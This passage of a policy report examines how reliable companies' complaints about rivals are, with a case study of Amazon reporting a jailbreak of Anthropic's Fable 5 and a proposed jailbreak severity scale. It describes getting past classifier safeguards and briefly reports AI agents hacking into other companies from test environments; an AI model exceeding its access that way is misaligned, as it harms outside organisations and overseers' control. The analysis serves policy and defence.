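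Scherer's point about run rates was more basic than Dresser's about cloud sales. OpenAI expected to earn about $35 billion in 2026, half the run rate it predicted for the end of the year, according to Dong (2026), who summarised Bloomberg's reporting for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. But OpenAI used run rates too, and Dresser's accusation was based on a comparison of two run rates. As a competitor, OpenAI had a strong reason to attack the accounting choice that made Anthropic look larger, and much less reason to question a measure that made both companies look larger.

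## How often do rivals' complaints hold up?

No study in any field seems to have checked how many of a large set of rivals' complaints were true. The closest is a count of petitions in which drug companies asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against cheaper copies of their products. The FDA denied about nine in ten of these petitions. Studies of antitrust, corporate fraud and AI rules each cover a narrower question.

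Of the ways a complaint can fail, rejection is the easiest to count because the enforcer has the file. But enforcers also reject accurate complaints, either because they lack staff or because a court could handle the dispute. If an enforcer rejects 90 complaints out of 100, and 40 of those were accurate but too minor to pursue, the rejection rate is 90% even though only 50 of the rejected complaints were wrong.

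A complaint is *false* if its factual claims are wrong. Measuring how many complaints are false would require investigating all of them, including those the enforcer dropped. A true complaint may still *lack public benefit*, because the violation was trivial or because the remedy harmed customers more than the violation did. A false complaint can do some good if it leads officials to a real, related problem.

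### Antitrust

*European Antitrust Policy 1957-2004* (Carree, Günster and Schinkel, 2010) covers all 538 formal decisions that the European Commission took in those years under the treaty's main competition articles. It records how each case reached the Commission, how long the investigation lasted, the type of decision and any fines imposed. These decisions can't give a success rate for complaints, because the Commission closed many cases without a formal decision. Some of the decisions also did not arise from complaints, since for most of the period companies could notify their own agreements and ask for clearance. Van Rompuy's later study covers only rejections, so it can't provide a success rate either. Calculating one would require following every complaint from the day it arrived.

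Private lawsuits are better documented. In 1986 Steven Salop and Lawrence White reported on a Georgetown University project that had collected data on more than 2,000 private antitrust suits filed between 1973 and 1983 in five federal court districts. Competitors of the defendant brought more than a third of the suits, more than any other group of plaintiffs. Most suits settled, and plaintiffs lost most of the ones that courts decided.

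The losses don't necessarily mean that the suits were weak, for a reason George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984. The two sides usually settle when they agree on who would win, so the cases that reach judgment are mostly the doubtful ones. Suppose that out of 100 suits, 60 are plainly sound and the defendants pay, 20 are hopeless and the plaintiffs give up, and the remaining 20 go to trial and split evenly. Plaintiffs win half the trials. They would also win half if 20 suits were plainly sound and 60 were hopeless.

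Settlements are no better a guide, because a defendant facing triple damages may pay to get rid of a weak claim. The sample is also old. In 1986 the Supreme Court made it easier for judges to end weak antitrust suits before trial, which probably changed both which suits competitors file and how much they settle for.

Espen Eckbo and Peggy Wier (1985) used share prices to test whether the US agencies were challenging the right mergers. Competitors gain from a merger that raises prices, as Baumol and Ordover pointed out the same year, so their shares should rise when the companies announce it and fall when an agency sues to stop it. In mining and manufacturing mergers from the early 1960s to 1981, competitors' shares rose a little at the announcement but did not fall when an agency sued. Eckbo and Wier concluded that most of the challenged mergers would not have harmed competition.

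Share-price evidence bears only indirectly on rivals' complaints. If the agencies had been pleasing competitors by blocking mergers that would help customers, the competitors' shares should have dropped when the merger was announced and recovered when the agency sued. On average they didn't drop. But an average can hide a mix of helpful and harmful mergers, and one merger may barely move the shares of a competitor that has a dozen other businesses. Preston McAfee and Michael Williams showed in 1988 that the method failed to flag a merger they had other reasons to consider anticompetitive.

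Staff at the American agencies treat complaints from customers and competitors differently. The FTC's published data on mergers between direct competitors, which start in 1996, show that the agency nearly always acted when its staff had recorded strong complaints from customers, but they have no matching entry for complaints from competitors. The agencies' 2010 merger guidelines, since replaced, explained this caution about competitors much as Baumol and Ordover did. The agencies used facts that competitors supplied but did not routinely rely on their overall opinion of a merger. They gave that opinion more weight when they feared that the merged company would shut others out.

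The figures on customers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same staff judged how strong the complaints were and decided whether to act. They show what persuades officials, which may not be true. Ken Heyer, an economist at the Justice Department, argued in 2007 that customers can misjudge a merger too.

### Drug companies' petitions against generics

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug. Its maker doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials but must show *bioequivalence*, meaning the copy delivers the same active ingredient to the body at the same rate and to the same extent. Anyone may file a *citizen petition* asking the FDA to take or refrain from an action. Petitions aimed at a pending generic application are called 505(q) petitions, after the section of the law that governs them. In a typical one, a brand-name company asks the FDA to require more tests before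 approving the generic.

A brand-name drug loses between 45% and 90% of its market share within a year of the first generic's arrival, according to *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016). Once six or more generics are on sale, their price falls to about a quarter of the brand's.

Carrier and Minniti studied every 505(q) petition filed from 2011 to 2015, 124 in all, using a tracker kept by the FDA Law Blog. Brand-name companies made up 108 of the 118 filers, or 92%. By the time of the study the FDA had issued 109 rulings, which they counted as 100 denials and 9 grants. An earlier study by Carrier and Daryl Wander, covering a broader set of petitions from 2001 to 2010, found that the FDA denied 81%.

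The success rate depends heavily on how one counts the 23 rulings in which the FDA granted one part of a petition and denied another. Carrier and Minniti read each of these and counted 17 as denials and 6 as grants. The FDA counts such rulings separately in its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*.

| Count | Denied | Split | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier and Minniti, 2011–2015, with split rulings assigned to one side | 100 (92%) | – | 9 (8%) |
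| The same rulings, with split ones kept apart | 83 (76%) | 23 (21%) | 3 (3%) |
| FDA, fiscal years 2008–2023, leaving out withdrawn petitions | 189 (74%) | 58 (23%) | 10 (4%) |

About a quarter of the petitions got at least something, though often very little. Two companies asked the FDA to require extra studies of generic versions of Restasis, an eye medicine. The FDA refused but "granted" a request to disclose which testing methods it would accept. Carrier and Minniti reasonably counted that as a denial. In 2011, two other drug makers asked for limits on certain impurities in oxycodone painkillers that might damage genes, and the FDA agreed that applicants must meet a limit or supply toxicology studies. It refused the companies' other requests, including one that rival products match the impurity profile of the original drug. The companies were right about the danger but asked for too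 much. The FDA had been working on these impurities since 2002, so it would probably have dealt with them anyway.

Carrier and Minniti suspect that many petitions are filed to cause delay, and their best evidence is the timing. For 50 of the 129 brand-name products involved, a company filed a petition within six months of when a patent or regulatory protection expired. The FDA denied 49 of those 50 petitions and granted roughly one in seven of the others. A study of petitions from 2000 to 2012, summarised in GaBI Online's *Delaying generics using citizen petitions* (2017), likewise described them as a "last-ditch effort" against competition.

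Some clustering would occur even without improper motives, because a 505(q) petition by definition challenges a pending application, and generic makers tend to have applications pending when protection is about to run out. The difference in success rates is harder to dismiss, although it is based on only nine grants in total.

The average petition also grew from 14 pages in 2011 to 32 in 2015, and the FDA granted only 1 of the 31 longer-than-average petitions it decided. Teva, which sold the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, filed eight petitions between 2008 and 2015, two of them over 130 pages. The FDA denied all eight, the last on the day it approved the first generic. Copaxone's sales were then about $3 billion a year, or $8 million a day, so even a short delay would have covered large legal fees.

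The amount of delay the petitions caused is disputed. In its reports to Congress up to fiscal 2015, the FDA counted only six petitions that had held up approvals, delaying eight generics by 9 to 138 days. Carrier and Minniti think the FDA defined delay too narrowly. They found that it approved 6 generics on the same day it denied a petition and 17 more within a month of a denial, and they suspect that officials held back the approvals until they had answered the petitions. The FDA may have had another reason to do both at once, since a company that learns of a denial early can go to court before the generic is on sale. The FDA denied every petition in this group, but this is little evidence that the petitions lacked merit, because the agency would hardly approve a drug just after accepting an objection to it.

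An FDA denial comes closer than most rejections to a finding that the complaint was false, because the FDA has to answer the scientific argument, whereas the European Commission can simply say that a case isn't a priority. But a petition usually asks for a test or a rule, and officials may share the concern while thinking the existing tests adequate. The 92% rejection rate therefore doesn't measure how often the petitions' claims were false. Sound petitions can benefit the public by preventing harm to patients, but an unsound one can keep prices high for months even if the FDA never accepts its argument.

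### The rules Congress wrote for petitions

In 2007, Congress tried to stop companies from using petitions to delay competitors. The FDA may not delay approving a generic because of a petition unless it decides that the delay is necessary to protect public health. Congress gave the agency 180 days to answer, then cut the limit to 150 in 2012. The filer must certify that the petition includes the unfavourable data it knows about, give the date on which it first learned the information, and name anyone paying it to file. The FDA can also dismiss a petition at once if its main purpose is delay and it does not, on its face, raise a valid scientific or regulatory issue.

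As of 2016, the FDA had never used that last power, though it looked strong. An official would have to show both that the company had a bad motive and that its argument was empty, and a company with good scientists can nearly always produce an argument. In 2019 the agency announced that it would refer petitions filed mainly for delay to the Federal Trade Commission. It identified no such petitions in fiscal 2023.

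Companies filed 37 of these petitions in 2013 and four in fiscal 2023. The FDA thinks its 2019 guidance may have contributed to the decline. The number had fluctuated before, falling to 17 in 2015, and the agency says it is unclear whether the decline will last.

Because the law gives these petitions priority, the FDA has met the deadline partly by taking staff off other work, including petitions from people with no product to protect. A rule meant to limit the harm from rivals' complaints has therefore put those complaints ahead of other people's safety concerns.

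### How far the drug figures apply to AI

Petitions to the FDA about competitors' drugs are the closest measured parallel to AI companies raising safety concerns about each other. In both, a company tells officials that a competitor's product may be unsafe, relies on technical evidence that outsiders struggle to judge, and stands to gain if officials restrict the product. The FDA answers petitions in writing, so researchers can count the petitions that fail as well as those that succeed.

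The 92% figure should not be applied to AI, though. A generic copies a drug that patients have often taken for a decade or more, so serious new dangers should be rare, which makes complaints less likely to be right. A new *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, has no such record, and faults are much more likely.

Officials would also often find it harder to tell that a rival's complaint was wrong in AI than in generic drugs. The FDA holds the generic maker's full application and applies a settled test, whereas American AI developers do not need a regulator's approval to release a model, and nobody has settled how safe a model must be. Some AI complaints are very easy to test, though. An official can try a reported *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and see whether it works, although it takes more judgement to say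 how dangerous it is.

A drug company gains if its complaint delays a rival's approval, even if the complaint eventually fails. But a company that complains about an AI model already on sale gains only if officials restrict the model or the complaint scares off the model's customers.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Unlike the drug studies, which measure how many complaints succeeded, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) starts with frauds that had come to light and identifies who exposed them. The researchers collected shareholder lawsuits against American companies with more than $750 million in assets, for the years 1996 to 2004. They removed suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 cases. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to identify who had set the exposure in motion.

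In 64 cases the company's own management or board revealed the problem. Outsiders and employees accounted for the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
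| SEC | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

Competitors' own share is at most 4.6% and could be much lower, because Dyck and his co-authors don't separate competitors from clients, and elsewhere in the paper they describe the group as clients and suppliers. When they weighted the cases by the size of the fines and settlements, the group's share fell to 1.8%.

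Competitors see a company's prices and contracts but not its accounts. Employees and auditors mostly learned of the fraud from private information inside the company.

But the method probably undercounts competitors. Dyck and colleagues concede that an employee may have secretly tipped off the person they credited, and a competitor could do the same. If Circle's reported warning about Binance had gone to a journalist instead of a regulator, the journalist would have got the credit. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds. It can show that competitors expose few large accounting frauds, but it can't show how often their accusations are right, because it contains no false ones.

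The paper has some evidence on whether rewards encourage false claims. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, but only 14% of those in other industries. Weak lawsuits were no more common in healthcare, where 13 of 30 suits failed the paper's tests, compared with 272 of 471 elsewhere. These were shareholder suits, not employees' tips, so the comparison is indirect, but it doesn't support the fear that paying informants produces many bad cases.

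### Evidence in comments on AI rules

Companies also supply officials with information by commenting on proposed rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined responses to 40 requests for comment on AI from 10 US federal agencies. Of 13,698 comments, they kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, mass mailings and other unsuitable files. They then used software to extract the sources each comment cited and compared groups, controlling for comment length.

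A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly seven for a trade association's, about nine for a civil society group's and nearly ten for a university's. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at over three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies may leave some of the formal argument to their associations.

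Companies were no more likely than others to cite their own work, contrary to what Tran and colleagues expected. About half the business comments did so. But 64% of companies' citations to their own research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, and the researchers present it as a lead for further work.

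These comments address rules for a whole industry, and most don't accuse a competitor, so they can't show how reliable complaints about rivals are. A citation doesn't make a claim true, and a company may describe its own test results without citing anything. The researchers excluded reports that commenters attached as supplements, which may have contained some of the best evidence. They also left out requests for comment that never led to a government response.

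Tran and colleagues' main conclusion is that companies do not appear to be overwhelming officials with technical material through public comments alone. Companies have other channels, including lobbying and testimony to Congress, that the study did not measure. Tran and colleagues add that the thin citations are hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". That criticism may be unfair to a company whose best evidence is internal. Still, officials can't check test results that a company keeps to itself, whether its claim is about its own model or a competitor's.

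## What followed when Amazon reported a flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5?

In June 2026 Amazon told the US government that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic. A day later the government issued an order that took the model offline worldwide. Amazon was right that the safeguards had a flaw, but the outside experts who commented on its report considered the flaw minor.

### From release to shutdown

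In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave Mythos to 12 American technology and finance companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so that they could fix their software before hackers had similar tools. About 40 more software companies joined later.

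On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Mythos 5, available only to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which went on general sale with much stronger safeguards. These were chiefly *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, an Axios article, cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release several times and officials had not objected.

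Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those from other companies.

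Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, they called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter that used export control law to require government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. American rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff as well as customers abroad. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

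Talks in Washington reached an impasse the following Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique Amazon had found. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Investor, host and competitor

Amazon is an unusual complainant because it had a great deal to lose. According to GeekWire, it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest as much as $20 billion more. It sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and Anthropic trains and runs them partly on Amazon's chips, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. But Amazon also develops its own models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of twelve developers' policies by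 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, includes Amazon's.

As an investor and supplier, Amazon had good reason to want Fable 5 on sale. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so a 1% fall would have cost the owner of a hypothetical 10% stake almost $1 billion. Amazon's own models might have gained some business during an outage, but customers could also have switched to Anthropic's older models, or to OpenAI and Google. The Chinese lab Z.ai was one visible beneficiary. Its GLM-5.2 model had the highest score among accessible models on a test of multi-week tasks while Fable 5 was unavailable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

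Amazon also had an ordinary security reason to report the flaw. It runs computing services for many companies and public bodies, and attackers with a better hacking tool would threaten them. Publicly, Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

The evidence for a commercial motive is therefore weak in Amazon's case, but other companies were involved too. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon had called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, while GeekWire counted Amazon among the five. Neither outlet named the others, so readers cannot tell whether they sold competing models. It is also unclear how much new evidence their calls provided. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, refers to reports that researchers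 at several companies had jailbroken the model. But if the callers were only repeating what Amazon had found, they gave officials no additional evidence.

### What made the government act?

Amazon's call started the final sequence of events, but accounts differ on who began the conversation. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Sources familiar with Amazon later told Fortune that Jassy had raised the subject himself. Both could be true if officials asked for general impressions and Jassy volunteered the flaw. Who raised it matters because a company that only answers officials' questions has not instigated enforcement.

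It is also unclear how much warning Anthropic had. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly notified the company, but they don't give a date. Fable 5 had been on sale for two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic had very little time to fix the problem beforehand. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. That is hard to reconcile with a full warning from Amazon, unless Anthropic was describing only what the government had shown it.

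Security officials had been worried about Anthropic before Amazon called. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Herrera and Nolan's summary of a *Washington Post* report. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would receive Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms operator that officials thought might have Chinese links. A source close to Anthropic said that it promptly ended a telecoms company's access when the government asked. Other reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

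Semafor also reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the same jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, denied that the order was related to that dispute. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order when Amodei refused.

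The order fits the older worries better than it fits the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. It restricted foreigners, although a jailbreak works equally well for Americans. But officials may simply have used the quickest legal tool available. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and was on "very shaky legal ground".

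Amazon's report probably determined when the government acted, and it gave officials a specific reason to act. It is unknown whether the NSA would have won the argument without it.

### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic confirmed Amazon's factual claims that the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The dispute was about how much this mattered.

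Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the demonstration code. The eight it lists include Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It concluded that Amazon's technique got past the classifiers only for routine defensive work within that margin.

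Anthropic ran these tests itself, though the government and Amazon had joined in reviewing the evidence. Its post does not explain how it prompted the other models, which matters because finding a flaw is much easier for a model pointed to the right piece of code than for one searching a whole program. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. If the same technique could have made Fable 5 look for much harder flaws, the weaker models' success on the easy ones would not show that. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it published no test results that would let others check.

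Two outside security experts broadly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask, and that the government's response was far out of proportion. Andrew Morris, founder of GreyNoise Intelligence, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

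The administration argued that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, and an official told Axios that other models did not reach the level that made Mythos a national security threat. Anthropic itself had said that models of this kind were too dangerous for the public, and Fable 5 was such a model behind filters. On this view, it mattered little that weaker models could do the same task, because a filter had failed within days and the next failure might release something worse. An administration source also complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, which by this account dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the flaw or paused access.

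That concern is reasonable, but Amazon's finding added little to it. According to CNAS, Fable 5's documentation reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step work within days. Anyone who read the documentation could learn that skilled testers could get past the safeguards.

The most useful opinion would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing centre. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A report from CAISI with the test results would be stronger evidence than Anthropic's summary. If the summary is fair, the government's own specialists thought well even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. Lutnick's statement on lifting the controls did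 not address the quality of the safeguards. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Later tests suggest that the order applied to one of the better-protected models. In July the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Fable 5 had its extra classifier by then, but that classifier covers only one technique. A regulator that ranked models by the weakness of their safeguards would have acted first on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1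 Pro, although it might still have worried most about the model with the greatest hacking ability.

### What the order achieved

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, but Anthropic gives no figure. Even a small error rate could matter, because very few people use the technique. If 100 out of a million coding requests used it, the classifier would stop 99 of them. If it also wrongly blocked one in every 1,000 harmless requests, it would block about 1,000 of those, ten times the number of requests that used the technique.

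The security gain also looks small. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic lists among the models able to find the same vulnerabilities. As Tom's Hardware notes, the filter detects the reported kind of request but does not change the model's underlying abilities, so it does nothing about undiscovered techniques.

However, the order caused an 18-day outage of Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Politicians in France and Britain cited the shutdown as a reason not to depend on American AI. The order also interrupted Mythos 5, which companies were using to find and fix holes in their own software, so defenders lost some time too.

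The clearest public benefit is Anthropic's set of promises to the government. It agreed to give designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with the testing, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government research. The promises are voluntary, and some continue work that was already nearly two years old. They mainly concern models that Anthropic is about to release, and do less about what its systems do internally. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies from internal test environments.

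Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an article by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and others, contrasts this open channel with Anthropic's much more restricted programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It attributes the difference to outside pressure, since officials had complained about hacking and the severity of the risk does not appear to explain it.

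### Can a security report become a commercial weapon?

Nobody has shown that Amazon meant to hurt Anthropic, and Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls. But a company that wanted to hurt a competitor could learn from what happened.

Demanding evidence can filter out untrue complaints, but it will not filter out most jailbreak reports. Specialists expect every current model to have some weakness, so a company with a capable research team can nearly always produce a true report about a rival. FAR.AI estimated that a working attack cost less than $300 each for two of the four models it tested. If officials respond to any working jailbreak by taking the model off the market, a company can remove a competing product for weeks at almost no cost.

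When Anthropic took the models down, it warned that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". A company with an established product could gain even from a rule that froze everyone's releases, because its newer competitors would have nothing to sell.

The threat of retaliation might discourage frivolous reports, because the complainant's own model has weaknesses that the target can report the next day. But it might also lead companies to leave each other alone, as Microsoft and Google did under their truce, and officials would then hear about fewer serious flaws. The threat is also effective only if officials treat all companies alike. The Information reported that the government was unlikely to extend the restriction to other AI companies, and Anthropic was already in dispute with the administration. A similar report about a company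 the administration favoured might have led only to a phone call and a software update.

Reports like Amazon's are worth encouraging. Amazon's researchers did security testing that Anthropic did not have to pay for, and Anthropic could have acted on the result whatever Amazon's motives were. The harm came mainly from the remedy. A deadline for fixing the flaw would have given a hostile competitor much less to gain and, if Anthropic was right about the severity, would have protected the public about as well as a shutdown. Officials can confidently choose the milder remedy only if they can quickly tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one.

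### A scale for severity

When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It soon published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates each finding on four measures:

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do as much | The output gives experts a significant advantage |
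| Breadth | The technique works on one narrow target | It works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, for example when nobody can fix the flaw soon, but they may not lower it. A finding that scores zero for capability gain stays at CJS-0 however easy it is to use.

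If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's report would probably be rated CJS-0. A scale that gives a zero to a report that embarrassed the accused company invites suspicion, but Amazon helped draft it, which is some reassurance. The principle is also sound, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from one more source.

The principle has the awkward consequence that a jailbreak's score falls as other tools catch up. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would score high, but one that finds it today would score zero because every scanner now detects it. Likewise, if one company sells a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' equally powerful models score as less severe, even though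 attackers are better off than before. Officials could use the scale to judge a single report, but they would need another measure to see that the whole industry was getting less safe.

CNAS proposed a different set of measures on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Like Anthropic, it would consider how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the released material is compared with what is already available, and how easily the method could spread. It would also consider whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task that the model carries out on its own. The bigger difference is that CAISI and the NSA would do the scoring. They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and try it on models across the industry before the government chose a response. In June, that procedure would have independently tested Anthropic's main defence, which was that other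 models could do the same.

Anthropic's draft has not been widely adopted. SecurityBrief UK was covering it by 3 July, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compared it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard for rating ordinary software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, is well placed to maintain a shared version. In September, the Forum's *Publications* list included nothing on the severity of jailbreaks. On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Forum had proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's four measures, but the resemblance alone does not prove that the Forum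 started from Anthropic's draft.

No government is known to use either scale. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' abilities but chose not to publish it, so companies cannot tell from it how officials would grade the next jailbreak a competitor reports.

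## Did rivals' opposition to OpenAI's restructuring lead to safety commitments?

In October 2025 OpenAI made safety commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who in return agreed not to oppose its new corporate structure. Two competitors had tried to stop the restructuring: Meta and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who ran the rival AI company xAI. There is little evidence that either brought about the safety terms. Musk's opposition may have done more to raise the price OpenAI paid its own charity, and his lawsuit later produced useful testimony about whether the safety terms work.

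### Why two state officials had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, but it capped investors' profits and left the nonprofit's board in control. When the board fired Altman as chief executive in November 2023, most employees threatened to quit, and he was back within days.

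In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to move control of its main business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, the nonprofit would pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education, and the new company would run everything else.

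A charity has no owners who can sue if its directors abandon its purpose, so American states rely largely on their attorneys general to enforce it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even those incorporated elsewhere.

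These powers apply to charities rather than AI models. The review covered safety because releasing dangerous models for profit would betray the mission for which people had funded OpenAI. The officials also had leverage. Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round.

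### What each opponent wanted

The consumer group Public Citizen was among the first to complain. After Altman's firing, it wrote repeatedly to both states, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. It argued that OpenAI no longer behaved like a nonprofit and should have to become an ordinary business, with whoever took control paying a premium to a completely separate charity. Blue Cross of California did something similar in the 1990s, giving more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Public Citizen estimated OpenAI's premium at $30 billion or more. Its *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation* also raised safety concerns, noting that the company's safety leaders had left and that Altman headed the group that replaced their team. But Public Citizen mainly asked for the charity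 to be paid and made independent, not for it to stay in control of OpenAI.

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, later left, and founded xAI in 2023. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board and award damages to OpenAI's charity. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI.

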